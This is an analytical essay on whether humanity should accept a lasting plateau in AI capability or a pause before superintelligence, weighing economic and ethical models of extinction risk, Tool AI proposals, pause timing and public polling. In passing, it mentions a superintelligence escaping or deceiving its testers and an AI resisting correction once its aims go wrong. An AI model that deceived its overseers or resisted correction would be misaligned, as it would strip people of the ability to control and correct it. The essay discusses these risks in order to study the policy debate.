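A late pause also allows better tests. In one version of the model, the risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, which averages 50%. A system's chance of failing a test equals its risk. One pass lowers the estimated risk to about 20%, and one failure raises it to about 80%. People can then launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing.

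In these models, however, catastrophe can happen only when people launch the system. Anyone who fears that a superintelligence would escape during testing, or deceive its testers, has reason to stop earlier.

Better medicine could also justify a long wait. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, Bostrom thinks it might make sense to launch superintelligence 50 years from now, because most people alive today could expect to live that long. He thinks AI just short of superintelligence is more likely to raise death rates, for example through new bioweapons, than to lower them quickly, since medical trials take years. But he does not estimate the chance of a medical breakthrough, which could determine whether a fifty-year plateau is good or bad for people alive today.

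### Who can afford to wait

An average hides large differences between people. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's formula gives no wait for someone who expects to live another eight years and a wait of about 13 years for someone who expects another sixty. People who are poor or unhappy also have less to lose from a catastrophe and more to gain from AI.

On a prioritarian view, a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is worse off. Bostrom argues that this view favours an earlier launch, because the old and the sick cannot wait for a launch to become safer. People in poor countries also have fewer years left on average, even after allowing for their younger populations. The gap in life expectancy at birth between the richest and poorest countries can exceed 25 years.

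Someone might object that an 80-year-old has already had a full life, whereas a child killed by a failed launch of superintelligence has not. If life beyond about 70 adds little value, a successful launch is worth less and the interests of the young count for more, so people should wait considerably longer. Bostrom replies that extra years seem less valuable in old age mainly because old people are often ill, lonely or in pain, which superintelligence might change. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This suggests that they valued their time highly.

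That reply deals with the value of late life, but a prioritarian could still give special weight to avoiding very short lives. A failed launch would kill children, whose lives would be among the shortest. The argument also assumes that poor people would get the new treatments. Bostrom acknowledges that the country leading AI development might benefit more than others, but leaves this out of his analysis.

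Concern for relatives does not clearly favor waiting or hurrying. Grandparents may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake, while younger people may want to hurry for the sake of their parents and grandparents.

### Longer lives justify more risk than higher incomes

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) asks how much extinction risk people should accept for faster economic growth. In its simplest model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Jones, an economist, made up the 1% figure for illustration and chose a growth rate about five times the American average to be generous about AI's benefits.

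People should keep using the AI until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, which here is 10. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is currently worth about 6 years of consumption. This value rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying.

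How quickly it rises depends on γ (gamma), which measures how fast extra consumption loses value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. If γ is 2 or 3, well-being has an upper limit, and rich people gain little from becoming richer.

| γ | Years of using the AI | Growth in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
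| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio falls to 5, which is already below 6, so people should not use the AI at all, even if γ is 1. A small change in an unknown risk therefore changes the best choice from forty years of rapid growth to stopping immediately.

Jones's second model is closer to the choice between a plateau and superintelligence. People face a single risk of extinction, when they adopt the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, so they live to 100 on average. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite immediately, and the death rate may also halve. The table gives the highest risk worth taking.

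| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Even infinite wealth justifies only a 7% risk of extinction when γ is 2. The average American today already scores 6 on the resulting well-being scale, which has a maximum of 7, and ordinary growth would eventually close most of the gap. The benefit of longer lives has no such limit, because each extra year is worth nearly as much as the last. Jones says that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units" because both change people's chances of being alive. If AI halved the death rate without raising growth, his formula would still justify a 26% risk.

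The case against a plateau is therefore mainly medical for people alive today. If γ is 2 and existing kinds of AI could halve the death rate by themselves, even infinite consumption would justify only about a 6% risk. Jones notes that poor people have more reason to gamble for money, because extra consumption is worth more to them.

Jones also counts people born later, so his figures do not come from a strict person-affecting view. When he gives the future more weight, the tolerable risk for infinite consumption falls from 7% to 3% if the death rate stays the same, but rises to 91% if the death rate halves. Part of that increase comes from a larger population. Jones leaves out safety research that could make waiting worthwhile. Bostrom mentions a 2024 extension by Houlden that adds safety progress during a pause and economic growth from sources other than AI.

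### An estimate that leaves almost no room for risk

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a much more cautious result. They consider AI that can do all economically valuable work better than people, and calculate the chance of doom from four probabilities: that such AI arrives, that it takes over important decisions, that its aims are misaligned, and that initially good aims later go wrong and the AI resists correction. If the AI were certain to arrive and take over, with a 20% chance that its aims were misaligned and a 10% chance that initially good aims later failed in this way, the chance of doom would be 28% (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.10).

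They then compare a future in which consumption grows by 1.75% a year without an AI takeover with one in which it grows by 5% to 40% a year after one. If growth reaches 30% and people discount the future by 1% a year, the representative person in their model would tolerate a 69% chance of immediate extinction when γ is 1, but only about a seven in a million chance when γ is 2. In practice, a person with a γ of 2 would prefer never to develop such AI, because nobody could show that the risk was that low.

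That tiny figure depends heavily on how Growiec and Prettner measure consumption. Their results imply that people today consume roughly 47,000 times the minimum needed to stay alive. When γ is 2, this puts people's well-being within about 0.002% of the maximum, so even enormous growth can add almost nothing. Jones instead sets the scale by what Americans pay to reduce their risk of dying, which leaves more room for improvement and makes his 5% to 7% a more believable estimate for the same γ. Growiec and Prettner also leave out any fall in ordinary death rates, the benefit that matters most in the other two papers.

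They do find one case in which a planner would accept certain extinction. With γ at 1, growth of 30% and a 1% discount rate, the AI is worth having even if it will kill everyone after about 85 years. Without life extension, most people alive today would be dead by then, so the main victims would be people not yet born.

### The dispute over the 97% figure

Bostrom adds in a footnote that the risk in his models can also stand for the share of humanity that a launch is expected to kill. A 97% chance that everyone dies then counts the same as the certain death of 97% of people. One critic restated this as a proposal to kill about 7.8 billion people now so that the remaining 240 million can live for 1,400 years. Nearly everyone would find this monstrous, but it gives the same average life expectancy as a launch at the highest risk his models accept.

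The critic added that the gamble is worse, because if 3% of people survive, they can have children and rebuild, whereas a failed gamble leaves nobody. Jones concedes a similar point about his own model, which counts the death of 10% of the population the same as a 10% chance of extinction. He notes that many people see these as different, and that accounting for the difference could lower the tolerable risk.

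Bostrom has replied that he never meant 97% as an acceptable risk. It is the level of risk at which launching stops raising life expectancy in a very simple model, and his later models allow for caution and other complications. He also thinks that picking people at random and killing them may be morally different from allowing a technology to develop, even if the average results are the same. In a note to readers, he advises against fixating on the specific numbers.

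The moral difference between killing people and allowing them to die is real, but it does not fully answer the critic, because launching a system that its makers believe has a high chance of killing everyone is also an act. The later models still favour launching at substantial risk, so they do not remove the problem. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch in these models is when it reaches 32%. The critic's offer would then be to kill about 2.6 billion people for the benefit of the rest.

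### What living people want

The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that most people care about more than the length and comfort of their own lives. He expects that if they were asked what chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000, they would reject the question rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. He cares about future generations, and notes that Bostrom's discussion of concern for others covers only people alive now. He also complains that Bostrom's paper ignores consent.

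Someone who counts only living people can still accept much of this objection. If people want humanity to continue, extinction costs them something they value besides their remaining years. Suppose that humanity survives both in a plateau and after a success, and that each person values this survival as much as 100 extra years of their own life. The 97% threshold then falls to 91%. It falls to 57% if they value survival as much as 1,000 extra years, and to 12% at 10,000 years.

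Concern for humanity's future matters more when the medical gains are smaller. If success would extend people's remaining lives from 40 years to 60, the tolerable risk falls from 33% to 20% once they value humanity's survival as much as 40 years of their own lives. The objection therefore greatly weakens the case for gambling on ordinary medical progress. It weakens the case for gambling on a 1,400-year life much less, unless people care about humanity's future far more than about their own survival.

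Haggstrom also calls the paper's focus on living people a kind of "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom reach a reckless conclusion and then say he was only exploring one moral view. Another critic expected readers to remember the surgery comparison and forget the warning that the analysis does not support any particular policy.

Bostrom replies that he does not claim this view is correct or that he would endorse it all things considered. He says it may be one part of a more complex morality, or one party in a "moral parliament" that gives weight to several theories, and that studying each part separately is useful. That is a reasonable way to do philosophy, and the paper's subtitle says that it concerns existing people. But the paper also states without qualification that surgery is the appropriate analogy, and that claim depends on the moral view he declines to endorse.

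Barnett (2026) does endorse something close to this view in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*. He wants faster AI development largely because he expects it to bring better medicine and much greater prosperity to billions of people alive today. He argues that people rarely appeal to the next few billion years outside debates about AI. He thinks that if a catastrophe would kill the eight billion people now alive but not prevent the 10²³ lives that might follow, its harm should be weighed against the lives AI could save and improve. By this reasoning, the danger is still terrible, but it does not automatically outweigh every benefit.

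Some supporters go further and say that a pause would harm billions of people, not just fail to help them. They think a government that blocks the development of cures harms patients in the same way as a gunman who stops a surgeon from saving someone's life. Opponents reply that disease causes these deaths, and that nobody blames a scientist who retires a year before they would have discovered a cure.

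If AI plateaus because of a technical stall, nobody is withholding anything, so the deaths are a misfortune. A ban is more like the gunman's interference, because governments stop people from doing something that might save lives. But the surgeon in that example endangers only one patient, who has agreed to the operation, while a failed launch of superintelligence could kill everyone. Governments already restrict treatments that could harm bystanders.

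## The case that a plateau is a good outcome

People who would welcome a plateau rarely deny that superintelligence could do a great deal of good. Most of them think existing kinds of AI could provide enough of the same benefits that the rest isn't worth even a small chance of catastrophe. Others don't weigh the benefits against the risk, because they think nobody has the right to gamble on everyone else's behalf.

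### Most of the benefit from controllable tools

The physicist Anthony Aguirre thinks the danger comes from combining autonomy, generality and capability in one system. An autonomous system acts without a person directing each step, a general one can do many kinds of task, and a highly capable one performs at least as well as experts. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that nobody should build systems at the "triple intersection", where all three properties are strong. He calls systems outside it "Tool AI".

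| Strong properties | Example | Aguirre's advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomy only | A bot that bids in auctions | Build |
| Generality only | A small language model | Build |
| Capability only | AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | Build |
| Two of the three | A clever general system that only answers questions | Build, with major efforts to manage the risks |
| All three | Superintelligence | Do not build |

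Tool AI can still be dangerous. Aguirre compares it to a chainsaw, which can maim its user but, unlike a pet tiger, won't decide to attack. He wants people to keep making the important decisions. When a system does act alone, he thinks its makers should state the probability that it will fail and justify that number, as engineers do in other safety-critical fields. Ideally, they would prove mathematically that, for example, a person can always switch it off. Programmers can already prove simple properties of short programs, and Aguirre hopes AI will help them do the same for far more complex programs and properties.

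In *Close the Gates*, Aguirre (2024) proposed keeping developers away from the triple intersection by indefinitely limiting how much computation is used to train any one neural network and how fast the network runs. He estimated that training GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, took about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

He expects people to "lose surprisingly little" under such limits, because they have barely begun to use existing AI and many of the systems that outperform humans, such as those that recognise speech or make scientific predictions, are narrow. Physics and medicine already have researchers, so he would give them better tools instead of replacing them with "a million digital geniuses". A world with these limits would be better than one in which AI stalled for technical reasons, because narrow systems could keep improving.

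Aguirre accepts that some cures would take longer and calls this "a real cost". But he thinks humanity can wait for any benefits that require superintelligence until it is safe to build, and that "almost everyone" will still enjoy the rewards. That is true if the wait is short, but at today's rate of 62 million deaths a year, a thirty-year wait would see about 1.9 billion deaths, equal to almost a quarter of today's population.

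Keeping autonomy out of a general system is also hard. As Aguirre himself notes, developers can turn a language model that only answers questions into an agent with a "wrapper", a short program that repeatedly prompts the model for the next step and carries it out. Customers have good reason to want agents, since a system that plans an experiment, runs it and interprets the results saves a laboratory more time than one that only gives advice.

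A limit on computation avoids this problem by restricting capability directly. But better algorithms can produce more capable systems with the same computation, so governments would probably have to keep lowering the limit to hold capability steady.

The best systems have also become more capable since Aguirre wrote *Close the Gates*, which cites METR's finding that AI could match people on well-defined tasks taking up to about 30 minutes. On a similar METR measure, leading models had reached 12 hours by February 2026. Aguirre thought people could probably manage Tool AI if it stayed about as powerful as the best systems of 2025. To hold AI to that level, governments would now have to withdraw systems that people already use. A higher limit would allow more autonomy and capability than he had in mind.

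The useful and dangerous parts of AI are easiest to separate when the task is narrow. The losses in a Tool AI world therefore depend on how much of medicine and science consists of narrow tasks, and how much needs a general system that can work alone for days.

### Ordinary technology may be enough

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are also optimistic about AI that falls short of superintelligence, but they do not want anyone to halt development. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades while people and organisations remain in control.

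They expect AI capabilities to keep rising indefinitely, but their work supports the case for a plateau, mainly through its account of where the benefits come from. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and industries reorganise around them. Each stage can only go so fast, and a cleverer model does little to speed up most of them.

Electricity is their main historical example. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power had little measurable effect on productivity. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Similarly, 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

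Safety concerns slow adoption further. One company's tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool based its predictions partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis.

Narayanan and Kapoor add in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that they expect AI's effects to come slowly even if capabilities improve quickly, so a disappointing new model is not evidence for their view. They also call the view "as much a prescription as a prediction" and want people to use the slow stages to decide how AI enters their workplaces and public services.

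Suppose AI takes forty years to spread. If it stopped improving tomorrow, most people would notice little difference for the first decade or two, because hospitals and firms would still be learning to use what they had. The loss would grow later, when better systems would otherwise have spread. This is a good argument that a twenty-year plateau would forgo few benefits, but a much weaker argument that a permanent one would.

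The same reasoning makes a plateau less necessary, because there is less danger to avoid if people can control AI with ordinary methods such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system can access. With a plateau worth 95 and a success worth 100, a 1% chance of catastrophe would favour carrying on. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject this calculation too, since they argue that nobody has a sound basis for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe without similar past events to count or a precise model, and that neither exists.

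They prefer policies that prepare society to absorb harm and recover from it, which they call resilience, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and better defences for hospitals and power grids. They oppose policies that try to confine powerful AI to a few organisations. The knowledge needed to build it is already widespread and building it keeps getting cheaper, so governments would need ever harsher measures to enforce them, and a single leak could undo those measures.

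*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) contrasts AI with nuclear weapons. A state that wants a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but AI has no equivalent bottleneck. The paper estimates that freely available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. This is a serious objection to enforcing a plateau by law, and to the strong restrictions Aguirre wants on releasing powerful models. It does not apply to a technical stall, which would give defenders decades to prepare for a fixed set of capabilities, although attackers would have just as long to learn to use them.

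Narayanan and Kapoor concede in the same essay that "an attacker does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". The delays that slow AI's benefits may therefore do little to slow some of its harms. Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that resilience needs competent lawmaking and cooperation between agencies, and that the US government has a poor record on both. So society may fail to use the time that gradual adoption gives it to prepare.

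### Whether anyone may gamble for everyone

Some opponents of superintelligence treat the question of how good a plateau would be as secondary. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi approaching a canal bridge that has begun to lift. The driver asks you and two family members whether he should try to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car, so any sane passenger would refuse.

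Häggström thinks AI companies have even less excuse than the driver. They don't know how large the risk is, they endanger eight billion people instead of four, and they haven't asked for permission.

The example is less decisive about the size of the risk than it first seems. If each passenger has 40 years left to live, a 1% chance of death shortens their life by about 146 days on average, which is far too much to give up for five minutes. Many people would gladly accept a 1% risk for the extra 1,400 years in Bostrom's simplest model, but the passengers should still be the ones to decide.

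Häggström accepts that some risks are too small to need permission, since even crossing a road has a minute chance of eventually leading to a world war. Aaronson calls the highest probability of extinction a person would accept from AI development their "Faust parameter". He sets his own at 2% because humanity faces other threats from which AI might save it. Häggström doesn't give a figure, but he says his is far below the current risk, which he believes is at least 10%. Even a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 deaths on average.

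He also warns against applying such a limit to one product at a time. If each new model carried a 2% chance of extinction, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. As with a state risk, the total danger would grow for as long as companies kept releasing stronger models.

The economist Nicholas Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, objects that people endanger others all the time. Drivers sometimes kill pedestrians, and anyone who goes out with flu may pass it on. He concludes that putting others at risk can't be wrong in itself, so the argument depends on the numbers. Häggström could agree that imposing small risks is acceptable. But driving rules come from governments that voters can replace, and most people who bear the risks of traffic benefit from it. Accepting these everyday risks doesn't show that a company may decide by itself to impose a 10% risk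 on everyone.

It is harder to say what permission would involve. If every person on Earth could veto advanced AI, as a patient can refuse treatment, one refusal would stop it. Häggström notes that the same rule would have stopped much of the technological progress that made people richer. He therefore asks for democratic rather than individual consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. People who are outvoted would still face the risk against their will. In *Full speed ahead!*, he sets the minimum at "a solid majority of the world's population".

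A ban also affects people who haven't agreed to it. Someone with an incurable disease might accept a large risk for the chance of a cure, and a worldwide ban would remove that chance. Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to a principle of liberal democracy that supports this person's side. It holds that the state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that others can reasonably reject. Claims that superintelligence is dangerous and claims that it is safe are both controversial in this way.

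Häggström can reply that a ban leaves people facing the illnesses they already had, while a failed launch kills healthy people who wanted to wait. That is a good reason to make waiting the default until people have voted, though it matters less to a patient who will die before the vote. If consent is the deciding factor, a long ban needs public support as much as a launch does, and voters could choose to end a plateau or prolong it.

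### What surveys can show

Pollsters have surveyed Americans about this choice several times. Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* (2023) reported an early survey commissioned by the AI Policy Institute, a think tank. Three more appeared in September and October 2026, after leaders of AI companies had called for a slowdown. CBS News reported one in *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) covered another, by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* covered the third, by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos.

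| Poll | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Policy Institute/YouGov, September 2023 | 1,118 Americans | Whether regulation should actively prevent superintelligence | 63% of voters said it should |
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September 2026 | 2,051 US adults | Whether to slow AI development or stop it | Most favoured slowing down; very few wanted a complete stop |
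| AP-NORC, October 2026 | US adults | The speed of AI development | 64% "too fast", 27% "about right", 8% "too slow" |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | US adults | Whether AI is good or bad for society | 57% bad, 42% good |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | US adults | Whether the growth of AI brings a high risk of human extinction | 33% said it does |

These results show clearly that the public wants caution, but they are much weaker evidence that people want a plateau. Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast may want superintelligence in thirty years instead of three. The CBS News poll also found that most Americans want the United States to develop AI faster than China and think AI can lead to medical breakthroughs. A plateau would end any race with China and would probably delay some of the breakthroughs.

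The 2023 result comes closest to showing support for a lasting limit, because it concerns superintelligence rather than AI in general. In 2026, about eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and most also thought it highly important to grow the economy. Aguirre promises something close to that combination from Tool AI. These answers don't show which people would choose if they couldn't have both.

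Häggström wants consent from informed voters, and a brief survey answer falls well short of that. None of these questions included an estimate of the years of medical progress a halt might prevent, or covered what chance of extinction people would accept in return for a cure for ageing. Answers can also change with the news. A more useful survey would give people the main arguments on each side, let them discuss the trade-off, and then ask them to choose between a permanent limit, a long delay and continued development.

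All these respondents were also American, and Americans are about 4% of the world's population. People in poorer countries, who have more to gain from new medicine and faster growth, might answer differently.

### A good life without endless growth

An older argument is that a society can be better off if it stops getting richer. In *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), the philosopher John Stuart Mill wrote that the "stationary state", in which capital and population no longer grow, would probably be a considerable improvement on the England of his day. Earlier economists had dreaded it. Mill disliked a society in which everyone struggled to get ahead of everyone else, and he thought the best condition for human nature was one in which "while no one is poor, no one desires to be richer".

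Mill wanted human improvement to continue. He expected people to have more time for education, moral progress and what he called the "Art of Living" once they were less absorbed in getting ahead. Invention could continue too, but it would shorten the working day instead of adding to total wealth. He doubted that all the machines invented by his time had lightened anyone's daily work.

An AI plateau is almost the reverse of Mill's stationary state, since one technology stops improving while wealth and population can keep growing. His argument is still relevant because many people assume that a future without superintelligence must be disappointing. If Mill is right, people could make a plateau world much better by sharing its wealth more fairly and using existing machines to give everyone more free time. Aguirre has a similar hope for Tool AI. He expects it to displace many workers, and wants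 some form of universal income or assets, along with a culture that places more value on work best done by people.

Some people would also prefer a world that still needs their work. Bostrom argues in *Deep Utopia* (2024) that life could stay meaningful after machines take over all necessary labour. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström suspects that most readers will respond to the book's scenarios with "yuck". That reaction is some evidence of what people want now, but people have often disliked the idea of changes their grandchildren came to value.

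Mill limited his argument to rich countries. He thought poorer ones still needed to produce more, while the richest mainly needed a better distribution of wealth and slower population growth. The economics of the previous section supports this distinction. When γ is 2, Jones's well-being scale puts the average American at 6 out of a possible 7, and doubling that person's consumption adds only 0.5. Someone who consumes a quarter as much is at 3, and doubling their consumption adds 2. An average American can therefore reasonably be content with their present income, but most of the world has much less reason to be.

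An AI plateau would give up the chance that superintelligence would enormously speed up growth in poor countries, but it need not keep them poor. Rich countries reached their present standard of living without superintelligence, so others could in principle do the same with existing technology. Whether they do depends more on investment, trade and good government than on better AI.

Disease and old age are a bigger problem for Mill's argument. A person can be satisfied with their income and still want another healthy decade, and on Jones's assumptions extra years of life keep nearly all their value as they accumulate. Rich countries have not stopped ageing, so poor countries can't solve that problem by catching up with them. Mill gives people good reason not to risk extinction for more wealth, but little reason not to risk it for a longer life.

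Mill also has no answer that would satisfy a strict supporter of the total view. He valued solitude and wild nature, and did not want people to fill the Earth even if it could feed them. Bostrom's case against a permanent plateau depends on the opposite judgement, that a future with vastly more happy people would be vastly better.

### How long the limit should last

Very few of these writers want AI to stop improving permanently. Mill recommended a lasting end to growth, but he was writing about capital and population. Narayanan and Kapoor do not want a general limit on AI capabilities. Häggström would tell the leading companies to stop now, but under his argument they could continue once a well-informed majority agreed.

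Aguirre comes closest to proposing a permanent limit on AI. In *Close the Gates*, he writes "Not now, perhaps not ever" about building systems that surpass human experts, and he sets no end date for the limits on computation. But he also says humanity could later choose to develop such systems "deliberately, carefully, and as a species". Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long halt. They favor a plateau mainly for the sake of survival, so their case does not require Tool AI to provide nearly everything people want.

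A plan that Axios described in *First look* (2026) is much less restrictive. Under the plan, the United States, China and other powers would agree to a verified slowdown, so that companies reach superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. This would slow the transition without causing a plateau.

People who agree on a halt may disagree about when to end it because they value the plateau differently. The closer they think the plateau is in value to successful superintelligence, the safer an attempt has to be before they would prefer it to the plateau. Aguirre goes further and would wait until developers can build superintelligence in a "guaranteed safe and beneficial way". If nobody ever finds such a guarantee, his indefinite limit becomes permanent.

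## The case that a plateau is good only if it ends

Aguirre thinks humanity should wait to build superintelligence until it can do so safely. On the fourth view in this debate, what people do during the wait matters more than anything else about a plateau. They can use the time to make the transition safer and decide what they want from it. If they waste that time or never end the wait, they lose most of the benefits the plateau was meant to provide.

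### Keeping the choice open

One argument for waiting draws on Bostrom's 2013 claim that people may be confused about what is ultimately good and may not yet be able to imagine the best futures. He describes a perfectly reliable genie that offers humanity any future it asks for. Even if everyone agreed on the wish, they might choose a future that looked wonderful but turned out to be badly flawed.

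People this uncertain have reason to keep their choices open until they know more, and the worth of doing so is called option value. Bostrom thinks humanity should aim for a position in which it has far better judgement, international cooperation and technology, without its values having become corrupted on the way. The fastest route there may not be the best. If people have not learned to cooperate before they discover an easily made weapon that nobody can defend against, civilisation probably won't last. A plateau in AI slows technological progress and gives people time to improve their judgement and cooperation, but it doesn't ensure that they will.

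Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill have written about a "long reflection", a period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and works out what kind of future it wants before doing anything irreversible. In Ord's version, humanity begins this reflection only after reducing existential risk to a low level. An AI plateau would not meet that condition by itself, because nuclear weapons and engineered diseases would still be dangerous. At most, it could give people time to become safe enough to begin the reflection.

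A simple example shows how much the option to end a plateau can be worth. Suppose that a success is worth 100, a catastrophe 0 and a permanent plateau 40, and that superintelligence has an even chance of being safe. Launching it now is then worth 50 on average. Suppose also that thirty years of research would reveal whether it is safe, without making it any safer. People could then launch if it was safe and stay at the plateau if it wasn't, which is worth 70 on average if no other disaster happens first. This gain depends on people acting on what they learn. Waiting is worth only 50 if they would launch whatever the research showed, and 40 if they would never launch.

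### When to stop waiting

Research usually makes a technology safer as well as better understood, so people also need to know when further improvement is no longer worth the wait. Binder's rule is to keep waiting only while each year's percentage increase in the chance of success exceeds that year's background risk of not surviving. The rule works because a launch next year helps only if people survive until then and the launch succeeds, so the two chances have to be multiplied.

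Suppose the chance of success is 80%, and another year of research would raise it to 80.4%, a relative increase of 0.5%. Someone who holds the total view worries mainly about extinction during that year. The Stern Review, a British government report on climate change, assumed a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction, or 9.5% over a century, as Bostrom notes. At that rate, the chance of surviving the year and then succeeding is 80.3% (0.999 × 80.4%), which is higher than 80%, so waiting is worthwhile.

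For someone who counts only people alive today, the background danger is the chance that those people die. At the 2.5% yearly death rate in Bostrom's models, waiting another year lowers the average person's chance of living to see a success to 78.4% (0.975 × 80.4%), so waiting is a mistake. At the world's actual death rate of about 0.8%, it is still a slight mistake. People who hold the two views therefore disagree about waiting even when they agree on how dangerous AI is and how fast research is progressing.

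The same rule gives the total length of the wait. The table assumes that safety research cuts the remaining risk of catastrophe by 10% every year, and that extinction is the only background danger that matters.

| Yearly background risk | Risk at which to launch | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 0.09% | 51 years | 59 years |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 29 years | 38 years |
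| 1% | 8.7% | 8 years | 17 years |

On the total view, the best plateau under these assumptions lasts decades. The total view could justify a delay of ten million years for one percentage point of extra safety, but research can add more safety than that in a few decades, so there is no reason to wait that long. For the same starting risks, Bostrom's simplest calculation for people alive today gave a wait of less than a year in one case and about nine years in the other.

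The bottom row also shows why governments may launch too early. During a tense period, a government that sees a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction might want superintelligence for protection. It would accept a launch risk of almost 9%, even if humanity as a whole would do better to wait until the risk fell below 1%. Better safety methods could even do harm if they lowered the risk enough to persuade that government to launch, but not enough to make launching a good idea for everyone else.

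The rule accounts only for the near future, so it can fail if research makes no progress for several years and then achieves a breakthrough. Applying it also requires knowing the background danger, which Bostrom expects to rise as other powerful technologies appear. But the rule shows why this view rejects permanent waiting. If the yearly danger always stays above some fixed level, however small, a civilisation that only waits will eventually be destroyed.

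### What people have to learn during a pause

The speed of safety research determines these waiting times, and nobody has measured it. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, examines what a pause can achieve under that uncertainty. The model covers the period from when AI can do all of software engineering to when it outperforms top human experts at virtually every intellectual task. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe.

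Gan takes both figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and presents them as a scenario, not an estimate. In surveys, AI researchers give much lower chances of catastrophe, with medians of 5% to 10%.

In this model, running existing systems is a state risk, and each step to a stronger system adds a separate danger. A pause stops only the steps, so a short one reduces the total danger only if

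m × A > w

Here m is the share of later danger that a month of safety research removes, A is the danger still ahead, and w is the danger of running current systems for a month. Gan measures danger on a scale where 1.386 corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe. At the start, a month of ordinary safety research removes about 0.12 (0.086 × 1.386), while running current systems for that month adds only about 0.002, so pausing is clearly worthwhile. By month 16 pausing is no longer worthwhile, because current systems have become dangerous and little development remains for the research to make safer.

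If researchers learn nothing, m is zero and the pause only adds exposure. A year at the starting level without any learning would add almost a 3% chance of catastrophe, and thirty such years would bring it to 57% before the transition resumed. The model was built for pauses of months, not decades, but it shows how a long plateau could be worse than none if people did not use it to make AI safer. Some learning is likely, though. Gan assumes that even if developers stopped all dedicated safety research, they would still learn at half the usual rate, for example by studying systems in use.

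If developers move the computing power they would have used for more capable AI into safety research for a year at the start, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 15%.

That result supports an early pause, but Bostrom prefers a late one because researchers learn more from stronger systems. Gan tests this and finds that an early pause remains best even if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the transition. Starting the pause nine months in is better only if, in addition, half of what researchers learn at the beginning becomes useless by the end. Even then, the later start lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 30% to 27%.

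These gains all depend on the assumption that a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of later danger. Gan considers a regulator that promises to keep the danger below about 1.6% a month for each of three companies, and to delay development by no more than a year so that a rival cannot catch up. No policy can meet both limits if safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed. If it is at least 69% as productive, a year of pure safety research followed by development at the original pace meets both. At 69%, an 8% chance of catastrophe remains, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have got from AI over five years.

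Even a regulator with a sensible plan may therefore have to choose between safety and keeping the lead. If safety research is slow, the pause must be much longer, which gives rivals more time to catch up.

### Unused computing power

Computing power can keep growing while AI development stands still. In Gan's scenario it quadruples in a year, so a developer that starts a year late can follow its original path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety.

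It could also use the extra computing power to go faster. If it put half of its computing power back into capability research, it would progress twice as fast as it would have at the same stage without the pause. Bostrom warns that AI could then advance explosively, in a world that had no chance to adapt to intermediate systems. In the extreme case, a pause might last until dangerous systems could run on consumer hardware, where no government could control them.

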